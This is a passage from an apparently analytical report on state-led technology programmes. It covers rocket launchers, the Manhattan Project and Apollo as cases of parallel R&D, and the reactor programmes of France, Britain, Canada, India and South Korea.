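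While Europe waited for Ariane 6, ESA and the European Union had to buy Falcon 9 launches for some of their satellites. In June 2024, days before Ariane 6 first flew, Europe's weather satellite agency, Eumetsat, moved a satellite from the new rocket to Falcon 9. Amazon had ordered 18 Ariane 6 launches for its internet satellites in 2022, but it competes with SpaceX in that business and had reason to spread its orders. In 2023 ESA decided to hold a competition for private European rocket companies and buy launches from the winners, an approach much closer to NASA's cargo programme.

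### China's state launch company

The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned enterprise, designs and builds the Long March rockets. It carried out around 70 of China's roughly 90 orbital launches in 2025, compared with ISRO's five. State ownership therefore does not prevent frequent launches. CASC has several production lines and many more satellites to launch than ISRO, including those for a planned state internet network of about 13,000.

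CASC's sales abroad are a poor measure of its competitiveness. Since the late 1990s, American export rules have in practice kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets, which excludes most Western customers whatever the price. The Chinese government and other state bodies account for most of CASC's demand.

China is well behind in reusable rockets. CASC's Long March 12A reached orbit on its first flight in December 2025 but lost the booster it was supposed to land. The private company LandSpace had the same result with its Zhuque-3 a few weeks earlier. SpaceX had landed its first booster ten years before. In the speech that Cowing reproduced in October 2026, Isaacman said he expected China to have reusable rockets soon. The gap could close quickly, especially since private Chinese companies are now competing with CASC to solve the same problem.

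### Public money behind SpaceX

Opponents of state-owned laboratories often cite SpaceX as proof that public bodies cannot innovate. The usual reply is that SpaceX depended on public bodies. NASA paid almost half the development cost of Falcon 9 and Dragon, and in December 2008, when the company was close to bankruptcy, awarded it $1.6 billion for twelve cargo flights. The American military had already paid for some of SpaceX's first launches. The company's Merlin engine used a type of fuel injector developed for the Apollo lunar lander, and the firm that supplied the engine's first pumps had worked on a NASA engine. Dragon's heat shield also came from NASA research. SpaceX launched from government sites and tested parts of a later engine at a NASA centre.

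This reply is correct about the money and the technology but does not explain why SpaceX did better than its rivals. Boeing could draw on the same research and launch sites, and NASA gave it a larger contract for carrying astronauts. Reusable rockets show the difference more clearly. The DC-X, an experimental American military rocket, took off and landed upright in 1993. NASA later took over the project and ended it after an accident in 1996. SpaceX, which would profit directly from cheaper launches, paid for most of the work to turn the idea into a regular service.

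The original claim is still too broad, because Ariane 4 came from a programme that governments funded and CNES directed. NASA officials also devised the cargo programme, in which suppliers competed and NASA paid them by results. SpaceX's record supports letting one organisation control the whole design and sell to other customers, but it is only one company. Rocketplane Kistler and Boeing had similar contracts and did far worse, so a government that copies the terms still has to find a capable supplier.

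## Large budgets and parallel designs: the atomic bomb and the race to the Moon

NASA had hired two companies to fly its astronauts, so it could still use SpaceX's capsule when Boeing's failed. Governments take the same precaution with designs in a crash programme, where they spend heavily to get something as soon as possible. If nobody knows which design will work, they pay for several at once and accept that some of the money will be wasted.

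### What the extra attempts buy

Suppose that each of several methods has a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. A single method has a 60 per cent chance of failing. The chance that three methods all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 78 per cent. A fourth method would raise this only to 87 per cent.

A government could also reach a 78 per cent chance of success by trying the three methods in turn, and it would usually spend less because it could stop at the first success. The extra spending on parallel work therefore saves time. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) illustrates this with an example from the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50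 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The table shows the average results.

| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three in turn | $80 million | 66 months |

Building three prototypes at once costs about $10 million more than building them one after another, and saves 19 months. Whether the time saved is worth the extra money depends on how urgently the air force needs the fighter. Building them one after another also lets engineers learn from each attempt before they begin the next, a benefit Nelson's figures don't include.

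*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects most clearly when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, met the first two conditions but not the third, because it paid for several full-size factories.

### Four ways to make bomb material

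An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which split other atoms in turn. Uranium-235 does this, but it makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1 per cent heavier. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders were considering four methods:

- gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, where the lighter atoms pass slightly faster;
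- the centrifuge, which spins the gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards;
- electromagnetic separation, which bends a beam of charged uranium atoms with a magnet, so that the lighter ones follow a tighter curve;
- a nuclear reactor, which turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, another bomb material that chemists can separate because it is a different element.

The leaders of the atomic bomb program could not tell which of the four methods was most promising, and they recommended pursuing all of them (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). James Conant, one of the leaders, had warned that dropping a method might mean unknowingly choosing a slower one.

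General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took command in September. When he asked how accurately scientists could estimate the material needed for one bomb, they said they might be wrong by a factor of ten. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Groves comparing his position to that of a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

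In November 1942 the project dropped the centrifuge because parts of the test machines kept failing under severe vibration. It took the other three methods to full-size production without the small pilot plants that engineers normally build first. On 1 December, the day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works.

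This haste was expensive. Groves had to shut down the first unit of the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, in December 1943 because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited its magnets. Contractors began building the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier. Its cost rose from an estimated $100 million to $500 million, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The contractors started with the power station, partly because the government could sell it if the process failed.

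By spring 1944 neither uranium plant was producing what the bomb designers needed. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, drew Groves's attention to a fifth method, thermal diffusion, which the navy had been developing on its own. The method uses a difference in temperature to separate the atoms. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could use its product as feed. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the navy's experimental plant. By spring 1945 uranium was passing through the thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants in turn.

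Lenfle argues that theories of parallel development had overlooked this possibility because they assumed managers would choose one winner from a fixed list. The simple calculation of 78 per cent also counts a partly successful method as a failure, although three such methods together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. But it also assumes the methods fail independently, and if a bomb had needed ten times as much material as expected, every plant would have been too small.

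In 1942 the project also abandoned centrifuges, which later became the best method of enriching uranium and are now used for most enrichment worldwide. The decision was still reasonable, because the machines were not ready and the aim was to have a bomb during the war.

### The redesign of the plutonium bomb

Los Alamos worked on two main bomb designs. The gun design fires one piece of fissile material into another. The implosion design surrounds a plutonium core with explosives that squeeze it from all sides. The gun looked simple and seemed likely to work with both uranium and plutonium, so Oppenheimer gave it priority and assigned only a small group to implosion.

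In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the scientists were sure that a plutonium gun would not work. The project then had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and too little uranium for the gun design.

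Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in about two weeks. In case the measurements proved wrong, he had the plutonium gun work closed down so that staff could resume it within the next month with little delay. Implosion required an almost perfectly symmetrical explosion, which nobody had achieved before, and the laboratory tried several approaches to each part of the problem. The test of 16 July 1945 succeeded, and an implosion bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August. Without the small group's earlier work, the plutonium factories would probably have contributed nothing before the war ended.

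### Who owned the plants and who ran them

The table uses figures from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which run to the end of 1945.

| Site | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee: gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27% |
| Oak Ridge: electromagnetic separation | $478 million | 25% |
| Oak Ridge: thermal diffusion | $16 million | 1% |
| Oak Ridge: other | $183 million | 10% |
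| Hanford, Washington: plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico: bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research, materials and overheads | $237 million | 13% |
| Total | $1,890 million | |

Designing the bomb accounted for only a twenty-fifth of the cost. Most of the money went on factories and the towns around them, which employed most of the staff. Contractor employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944 (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). Turnover was so high that Wellerstein estimates about half a million people had worked on the project by August 1945. Hanford's construction force turned over at 20 per cent a month, nearly as much as C-DOT's staff did in its worst year. The project could survive this because construction workers were easier to replace than designers, and Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, had at most a couple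 of thousand people.

Money alone could not buy scarce materials in wartime, because factories had to fill orders by official priority. The Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge of the bomb project, kept a general rating similar to that of other war construction so as not to attract attention, according to its own history (Manhattan District, 1947). But from September 1942 it could put the top rating, AAA, on any order that needed it. Even so, copper was so short that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnets at Y-12.

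The government owned the plants, and firms and universities ran them. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes the terms on which DuPont designed, built and operated Hanford. The government repaid all of DuPont's costs, protected the company against losses and kept the patents. DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering in the First World War, accepted a fee of one dollar and insisted on full control of the work.

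Despite these cost-plus terms, DuPont had reason to finish early, because it earned no profit and wanted to leave as soon as the war ended. Its engineers also brought practical judgement that the physicists lacked, and gave the first large reactor about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. In September 1944 the reactor shut itself down because a by-product was absorbing neutrons, and the spare channels later allowed it to reach full power.

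In January 1943, the chemical company Union Carbide signed a contract to operate the gaseous diffusion plant. Y-12's *A look back at Union Carbide's [first] 20 Years in Nuclear Energy* (2012) notes that the company ran government plants at Oak Ridge until 1984. The University of California ran Los Alamos and still held the contract almost fifty years later, according to *The University of California and the mobilization of science for national defense*. Like the Moon landing, the bomb is therefore better evidence for public money and a public goal than for having the state employ the engineers directly.

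### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about 4.4 per cent of federal spending. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the landing at $26 billion, or $318 billion in 2024 prices.

NASA used paper studies to compare three ways of making the journey to the Moon, and in 1962 chose to send a small lander down from a spacecraft in lunar orbit. It then developed only one rocket for the mission, the Saturn V. It kept competition for parts where it could afford a second attempt, such as the lander's descent engine. Two firms developed rival versions of that engine, and NASA chose between them in 1965. This approach was closer to Nelson's advice than the Manhattan Project's had been.

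NASA's main difficulty was making parts from thousands of firms work together, because contractors employed about nine in ten of the workers. George Mueller, who took charge of human spaceflight in 1963, came from a company that had supervised the engineering of the air force's missiles. He recruited General Samuel Phillips, the manager of the Minuteman missile programme, to direct Apollo. Phillips strictly controlled design changes. Once NASA had approved a design, an engineer who wanted to alter it had to describe the effects on weight, cost, schedule and neighbouring parts, and a board accepted or refused the change. This slowed individual engineers, but it stopped one firm from unknowingly making another firm's part useless.

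Mueller also changed how NASA tested the rocket. Wernher von Braun's team in Alabama had planned to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top, then add the real ones over several flights. Mueller ordered them to fly the complete rocket from the start. If the first stage worked, the same flight would also test the second and third, and NASA would need fewer rockets.

The method depended on thorough ground testing, in which NASA fired each complete stage before launch. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. The second shook violently and two of its engines failed, but engineers traced the causes, and the third carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. The sixth launched Apollo 11, which landed on the Moon in July 1969. The programme's haste also contributed to the deaths of three astronauts in January 1967, when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test.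 The investigation found serious faults in the capsule's design and workmanship.

### The Soviet lunar programme

The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, but its leaders did not approve a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. They divided the work between design bureaus, state organisations whose chief designers competed for political support. They assigned the landing and its rocket, the N1, to Sergei Korolev's bureau, and a flight around the Moon, with a different rocket and spacecraft, to Vladimir Chelomey's.

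These parallel projects gave the Soviet Union little of the protection against failure that Groves's had provided, because the two bureaus were working on different missions and one could not simply replace the other. The country's leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, quarrelled with Korolev over fuel and would not build the engines Korolev wanted, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Its engines were fairly small, so the N1's first stage needed 30, compared with five on the Saturn V.

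To save time and money, the Soviet programme never built a stand for firing the complete first stage. Kuznetsov's engineers tested a sample from each batch of engines, but the engines could not be fired twice, so those that flew had never been fired. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed while the first stage was still firing. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. The government stopped the programme in 1974.

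The missing ground test better explains the different results of the N1 and the Saturn V than the decision to test whole rockets, since both carried working upper stages from their first flights. Without that test, engineers had to discover in flight how the N1's 30 engines affected one another. The Soviet programme also had less money and time, and Korolev died in 1966. State ownership explains less, since Korolev's bureau already belonged to the state when it launched the first satellite. The Soviet programme lacked someone who could settle the designers' disputes early and hold them to one plan. Lenfle considers such authority essential to managing parallel projects.

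### When the goal was met

The two American programmes each had a goal that was easy to recognise once reached, a single customer, and leaders who cared far more about the date than the cost. Scientists also understood the basic physics before the heavy spending began, although plutonium's properties still surprised them. The value of speed depended on what leaders believed about their rivals. Gosling notes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Manhattan Project's leaders did not know this when they committed large sums to building one first.

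DuPont asked Groves in September 1945 to find another operator for Hanford, and left in 1946. More than 10,000 people had quit the project by the end of September 1945, and it shrank until late 1946 while Congress debated who should control atomic energy. The Cold War then created lasting demand for the plants' output. Gaseous diffusion became the only enrichment process the United States used, and DuPont returned in the 1950s to build new reactors, again for a fee of one dollar.

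Apollo had no such second customer. NASA's share of federal spending began to fall before the first landing and fell to about 1 per cent by 1975. NASA cancelled three planned landings, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. It stopped making the Saturn V, which nobody else ever bought. The programme did help the chip industry. According to Cuéllar and colleagues, Apollo and the Minuteman missile used over 95 per cent of all computer chips made in 1965, which gave manufacturers practice before they had many commercial customers.

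Scholars disagree about how far either programme can serve as a model. In a paper quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020), Lenfle and a co-author complain that modern project managers have become so attached to orderly phases that they distrust the trial and error that made the bomb possible. Lenfle accepts that the war supplied almost unlimited resources, but thinks the lessons about managing uncertainty apply more widely. That is plausible for combining and redirecting projects, but few governments will pay for several complete factories in peacetime.

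The historian John Logsdon, who studied Kennedy's decision, regards Apollo as the product of an unusual political moment and a poor guide to later programmes. Nelson, an economist, came to a similar view. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), he asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. He concluded that money and organisation are not enough where people disagree about the goal or do not know what would work. The same caution applies to calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, whose supporters do not all want the same thing. Even meeting a clear technical goal may not bring commercial success, because the bomb and the Moon landing never had to be cheap, whereas civilian reactors had to compete with coal.

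## Choosing and dropping designs: nuclear power in France, Britain, Canada, India and Korea

After 1945 several governments asked the laboratories that had built their first reactors to design civilian ones. Each laboratory promoted its own design, and the electricity company was bound by the choice for forty years or more.

### Why an early choice lasts

A country that chooses a reactor design also chooses the fuel factories, component suppliers, operator training and safety rules that go with it. If it later switches designs, it has to replace much of this.

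Experience building one reactor design makes it harder to switch to another. Suppose a known reactor costs $5 billion each time. The first three units of a better design cost $7 billion, $6 billion and $5 billion, and each later unit costs $4 billion. Ten of the new reactors would cost $46 billion, against $50 billion for ten of the old. But a utility that needs only one will buy the old design, and so will the next, so nobody gets the experience that would make the new design cheaper.

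Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses what economists call technological lock-in to explain why reactors cooled by ordinary water dominate the world market, although many engineers had thought other types better. The US Navy had developed water-cooled reactors for submarines, which gave this type an early lead. The claim that water-cooled reactors are inferior is hard to test, because no country built the alternatives in comparable numbers.

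Institutions can also keep a design going. *Entrapment in large technology systems*, a study of a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, accepts that no one would invest in such risky projects without firm commitments from the state and industry. But the same commitments can protect an inferior technology long after its sponsors should have dropped it.

The laboratory that invented a reactor knows more about it than anyone else, but it is a poor judge of whether to buy it. Its budget, reputation and staff's careers depend on the decision, and someone else usually pays for delays. Its pilot plant can show that the design works, but not what a reactor twenty times larger will cost to build and repair.

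Reactors differ mainly in two materials. The moderator slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more easily, and the coolant carries the heat to the boilers or turbines. Five types matter here:

- the gas-graphite reactor burns natural uranium, with graphite as its moderator and carbon dioxide gas as its coolant;
- the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) is a hotter British version that needs enriched uranium, which contains more uranium-235;
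- the light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both jobs, either under enough pressure to stop it boiling (the pressurised water reactor, or PWR) or allowed to boil (the boiling water reactor);
- the heavy-water reactor, such as Canada's CANDU, uses water with a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs so few neutrons that natural uranium will do;
- the fast breeder reactor has no moderator, usually has liquid sodium as its coolant, and makes more plutonium than it consumes.

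### France: EDF overrules the CEA

The CEA built gas-graphite reactors to make plutonium for French bombs and then adapted them to generate electricity. EDF, which had to run them, came to prefer the American PWR. President de Gaulle did not want to depend on American technology, but he resigned in April 1969. That November his successor's government sided with EDF and dropped the CEA's design, which had been used in only a handful of power stations.

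EDF then ordered PWRs in large batches under licence from the American company Westinghouse. The figures in the table come from *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler 2009).

| Series | Reactors | Output of each | Period of construction | Average time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 MW | 1971–1979 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 MW | 1974–1985 | 65 months |
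| CP2 | 10 | 900 MW | 1976–1987 | 67 months |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 MW | 1977–1986 | 78 months |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 MW | 1979–1993 | 90 months |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 MW | 1984–1999 | 126 months |

EDF's 58 reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months for a large sample of American reactors. EDF managed construction itself with thousands of its own engineers, and it refused to change a design partway through a series. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company, recalled telling inventive engineers that "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing".

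The CEA had meanwhile regained influence as a shareholder in Framatome, the company that made the reactors. The CEA wanted a fully French design, partly so that France could export without American permission. The resulting design, the N4, had faulty pipework and a troublesome digital control system, and nobody abroad bought it. By Grubler's count, France exported nine reactors, all of the original 900 MW type, to four countries.

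In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) estimated that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation, and described this as "negative learning by doing". But costs for individual reactors were not available at the time, so Grubler had to divide EDF's total spending each year among the reactors then under construction.

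Two years later, the state auditor published the actual costs in *The costs of the nuclear power sector* (Cour des Comptes, 2012). In 2010 prices, construction cost €1.07 million per megawatt at Fessenheim, the first plant, and €2.06 million at Chooz and €1.37 million at Civaux, the two N4 plants. Chooz therefore cost roughly twice as much per megawatt as Fessenheim, while Civaux cost only 28 per cent more. Some of the gap between these figures and Grubler's may come from interest, which only Grubler's included.

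Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used the auditor's data to recalculate the average yearly cost increase as 3.76 per cent, against 8.97 per cent on Grubler's estimates. They also found that experience reduced costs only when it was with the same type of reactor, which supports Boiteux's rule.

The cause of the remaining increase is still disputed. The Cour des Comptes attributes it to stricter safety standards, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with better safety records had cost more. Grubler thinks safety mattered less than design changes and the slower pace of orders after 1981. Both explanations fit the N4, which was safer, unfamiliar and the only reactor France was still ordering by the end of the programme.

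Central control let a few people agree on a plan quickly, but it also meant nobody was there to tell them that demand was slowing. In 1973 the official commission that planned the programme expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but the country used about 430. By the end of the 1980s EDF had too many reactors and a debt of some 230 billion francs.

The same planners expected breeders to replace ordinary reactors as uranium ran short. Superphénix, a 1,200 MW breeder, started in 1985. A sodium leak in 1987 closed it, and engineers needed ten months to devise a new way of loading its fuel. It received a new licence in 1994, ran briefly and stopped at the end of 1996. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin abandoned it the following year. Cour des Comptes (2012) gives its cost as €12 billion, about as much as seven of the ordinary reactors, and lists EDF as the main payer. EDF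 had been able to refuse the CEA's gas-graphite reactor but accepted the breeder.

France's next PWR, the EPR, did worse than the N4. Construction at Flamanville began in 2007, and the reactor reached the grid in December 2024, twelve years late. By then EDF's cost estimate had risen from €3.3 billion to €13.2 billion. Its builders had not started a new reactor for over a decade, so they had lost much of the practice that let them build the first series quickly.

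### Britain: the laboratory that could not be contradicted

The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), founded in 1954, designed Britain's nuclear weapons and its power reactors. Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, reports that it employed more than 41,000 people in the early 1960s and spent about a third of the state's civil research funding.

The UKAEA's customers had little say at first. In 1955 the government gave the national electricity authority one month to comment on its draft plan for the first nuclear power stations. The UKAEA's gas-graphite design, known as Magnox, worked, and British firms sold one station to Italy and one to Japan. But five groups of companies each built their own version, so nearly every station was a new prototype.

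The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) took over the stations in 1958. Its chairman, Christopher Hinton, could challenge the UKAEA because he had built Britain's weapons factories and had sat on the UKAEA's board. He doubted that nuclear electricity was yet economic and became interested in Canada's CANDU. According to *Going Critical* (Patterson, 1985), a member of parliament asked Hinton in 1962 whether the CEGB's needs guided the UKAEA's work. Hinton replied that "their activities are guided by what they think our requirements ought to be".

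Hinton retired in December 1964, two months before companies had to submit bids for the next station, Dungeness B. The government had told the CEGB to choose on commercial grounds between the UKAEA's new AGR and American light-water reactors. In May 1965 the minister of power announced that the AGR had won and told parliament that Britain had hit the jackpot.

The CEGB's published comparison put the cost of electricity at 0.457 old pence per kilowatt-hour for the AGR and 0.489 for the American boiling water reactor. The AGR had most of this 7 per cent advantage because the CEGB expected to refuel it while it was running. Operators have to shut down a boiling water reactor to change its fuel, so the CEGB added about 6.5 per cent to that reactor's cost. By 1985 no operator had refuelled the whole core of a commercial AGR at full power.

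The design was also unfinished. The UKAEA's pilot AGR produced about 30 MW, and each Dungeness reactor was to produce 600 MW. The steel lining of the pressure vessel distorted during construction, so the boilers did not fit and workers had to rebuild the upper half of the vessel's walls. The gas flowed hard enough to shake the fuel channels. The builder, Atomic Power Constructions, had collapsed by 1970, the year the station was supposed to open. The first reactor started in December 1982. Patterson puts the cost at five times the estimate, and Kelsey says it more than doubled after adjusting for inflation.

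Some officials had suspected trouble. Alec Cairncross, the head of the government's economists, thought the comparison was biased towards the AGR, but the Treasury felt it lacked the expertise to say so. Engineers at the Ministry of Power worried about the pressure vessel but did not tell the Treasury. When their colleagues tried to check the comparison with American reactors, the CEGB refused to give them the figures. The chancellor, James Callaghan, ignored the Treasury's warnings because expressing doubt in public might harm exports, though Britain never exported an AGR.

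In 1977 the economist David Henderson estimated that the AGR and the supersonic airliner Concorde had together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 money. His upper estimate for the AGR alone was £2.1 billion, according to *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a post on the science blog Soft Machines that argues the figure is too harsh. Henderson compared the AGRs with American reactors that Britain might have built instead. He assumed a price for them that implies about £800 million for a station like Sizewell B. Sizewell B, an American-style PWR that Britain later built, cost £2 billion in the same prices.

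That is a fair criticism of Henderson's arithmetic, but one PWR, built after a three-year inquiry and the accident at Three Mile Island, is not a good guide to what a series would have cost in the 1960s. The AGRs eventually produced a great deal of electricity, and the last of them should run until about 2030. Their owner will then have to dismantle them. The National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022) estimates the cost at £23.5 billion for all seven stations.

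Britain was slow to drop its own reactor designs. In 1977 the government's central policy staff recommended American designs, but the government decided to drop another British reactor, cooled by water, and order two more AGR stations (Hansard, 1978). Work on the fast breeder continued even longer. Writing later in Nuclear Engineering International, Henderson called it another error and described nearly half a century of work on it as virtually fruitless.

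Buying foreign designs did not solve Britain's problems either. According to Soft Machines, Britain later planned 18,000 MW of nuclear capacity from French, Chinese, Japanese and American suppliers. A decade after the plan began, only the French project at Hinkley Point was under construction.

### Canada: a good export that ran out of customers

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned enterprise founded in 1952, developed the CANDU with Ontario Hydro, the provincial electricity company. Canada did not enrich uranium and could not make very large pressure vessels. The CANDU avoided both problems by using natural uranium in hundreds of small tubes, which operators can refuel one at a time without stopping the reactor. Ontario Hydro lent engineers to the project from the start and later operated twenty of the reactors.

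Canadian suppliers sold twelve reactors abroad: four to South Korea, two each to India, Romania and China, and one each to Pakistan and Argentina. The two in China entered service in 2002 and 2003, ahead of schedule. Canada had lent China C$1.5 billion to buy them, but China also bought French and Russian reactors in those years and could choose among suppliers who all offered credit.

AECL was less successful when it worked without an operator of that kind. In the 1990s it began building two small reactors, called MAPLE, to make medical isotopes for a private company and replace a reactor that had opened in 1957. The designers had calculated that the chain reaction in the MAPLEs would tend to slow as power rose, an important safety feature. Tests showed that it tended to speed up instead, and AECL could not explain why. It cancelled the project in May 2008, eight years after the first MAPLE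 started up, having spent several hundred million dollars. A year later the old reactor leaked, and hospitals in many countries ran short of isotopes.

AECL also designed a new power reactor, the ACR-1000, but Ontario suspended its plan to buy new reactors in 2009 because the bids were too expensive, and AECL found no other customer. In 2011 the federal government sold AECL's reactor business to the engineering company SNC-Lavalin for C$15 million and a share of future royalties. In 2021 Ontario's public electricity company chose an American-Japanese boiling water reactor for its next plant. The CANDU's ability to run on natural uranium had once been a major advantage, but enriched fuel had become easy to buy, and most of the world's suppliers and regulators had experience only with light-water reactors.

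### India: one department in every role

India's Department of Atomic Energy has done nearly everything that France divided between the CEA and EDF. It runs the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. It also owns the Nuclear Power Corporation of India (NPCIL), which builds and operates the power stations, and BHAVINI, which is responsible for breeder reactors. The department's secretary also chairs the Atomic Energy Commission, which sets policy. The safety regulator reported to the commission for decades.

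Homi Bhabha, the department's founder, devised a three-stage plan because India has little uranium and a great deal of thorium. Heavy-water reactors would burn natural uranium and produce plutonium. Breeders would then use the plutonium to make more fuel, including uranium-233 from thorium. A third generation of reactors would run on thorium and uranium-233. Each stage depends on the one before, so a delay in the first holds up the other two.

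Bhabha's forecasts were very optimistic. In 1955 he predicted that controlled fusion would arrive within two decades (Basu, 2026, *India’s nuclear journey*). The table compares some official forecasts for nuclear power with the results.

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Built by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 20,000–25,000 MW by 1987 | About 950 MW |
| 1969 | 43,500 MW by 2000 | 2,720 MW |
| 1984 | 10,000 MW by 2000 | 2,720 MW |

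India's newest reactor, the eighth at Rajasthan, first sustained a chain reaction on 30 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026). Construction began in 2011. Once the reactor enters commercial service, NPCIL will have 25 working reactors with a combined capacity of 9,480 MW, according to IANS's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality* (2026).

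The physicist M. V. Ramana argues in *The Power of Promise* (2012) that these failures come from the department's position. It reports directly to the prime minister, has a monopoly on expertise and seldom faces outside scrutiny, so it can miss a target and then announce a larger one. Ramana also disputes its plans for breeders. Plutonium takes years to pass through a breeder and the reprocessing plant before it can be reused, and he and a colleague calculated that the department's projections of rapid growth did not properly allow for this delay.

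The department argues in its defence that other countries cut India off from nuclear trade. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then stopped helping with the power reactors, and the main nuclear exporters agreed to restrict their sales. Indian engineers had to finish the second Rajasthan reactor themselves and learn to make heavy water, fuel and large components. For years India also had too little uranium to run its reactors at full power.

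This explains much of the delay in the first stage, and Indian industry can now build 700 MW reactors, which is a real achievement. But the 1984 forecast was made ten years after the sanctions began. The exporting countries lifted their restrictions in 2008, and India's capacity then grew from 4,120 MW to the 9,480 MW expected shortly, about 300 MW a year. Two reactors bought from Russia supplied 2,000 MW of the increase. The sanctions still had effects after 2008 because they had left the industry smaller than it would have been, but they do not explain why forecasters did not allow for them.

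The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, near Chennai, belongs to the second stage. When construction began in 2004, the department expected to finish the 500 MW reactor in 2010 for 34.9 billion rupees (about $770 million). The cost has since roughly doubled, and the reactor first sustained a chain reaction in April 2026, more than fifteen years late. Pereira (2026) treats this as a triumph in *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough*. But Superphénix reached the same point in 1985, and its troubles came later, so it is still unclear whether the Indian reactor can run reliably and at what price.

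In December 2025 parliament ended the state's monopoly with the SHANTI Act. Private Indian companies may now apply for licences to build, own and operate nuclear power stations, but the government keeps enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production. The act gives the safety regulator its own legal basis. It also limits how much an operator must pay after an accident and makes it harder for the operator to recover that money from suppliers. Fear of such claims had kept Western companies away since 2010.

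India's government wants 100,000 MW of nuclear power by 2047, according to webindia123's *Indicates Indias scientific, technological prowess* (2026). The country would have to add more than 4,000 MW a year, about fourteen times its average since 2008. Private companies could help fund this, but they will need a reactor design, and for now NPCIL's heavy-water reactor is the only large one India owns.

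### Korea: licence, repeat, export

South Korea bought its first reactors ready-made from Westinghouse, AECL and Framatome. In 1987 it signed a contract with the American company Combustion Engineering for two PWRs and the knowledge needed to design more. The state electricity company, KEPCO, managed the project. The public laboratory, KAERI, sent engineers to work on the American design, and a state-controlled manufacturer learned to make the main components.

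KAERI had designed the core systems, but in 1996 the government moved that work and its staff to KEPCO's engineering and fuel companies. KAERI continued to do research but did not control what KEPCO bought. Design knowledge had also passed from a laboratory to industry in telecommunications, where Samsung and the other exchange makers learned ETRI's design by helping to develop it.

Korea then repeated a 1,000 MW version of the design about ten times before moving to a 1,400 MW one, the APR-1400. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and two colleagues found that construction costs had fallen by about 1 per cent a year between 1989 and 2008. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* uses such evidence to argue that nuclear power does not inevitably get more expensive with experience. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, and critics including Grubler objected that the Korean figures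 came from the utility and were unaudited. The steady pace of construction is easier to verify and supports the same conclusion.

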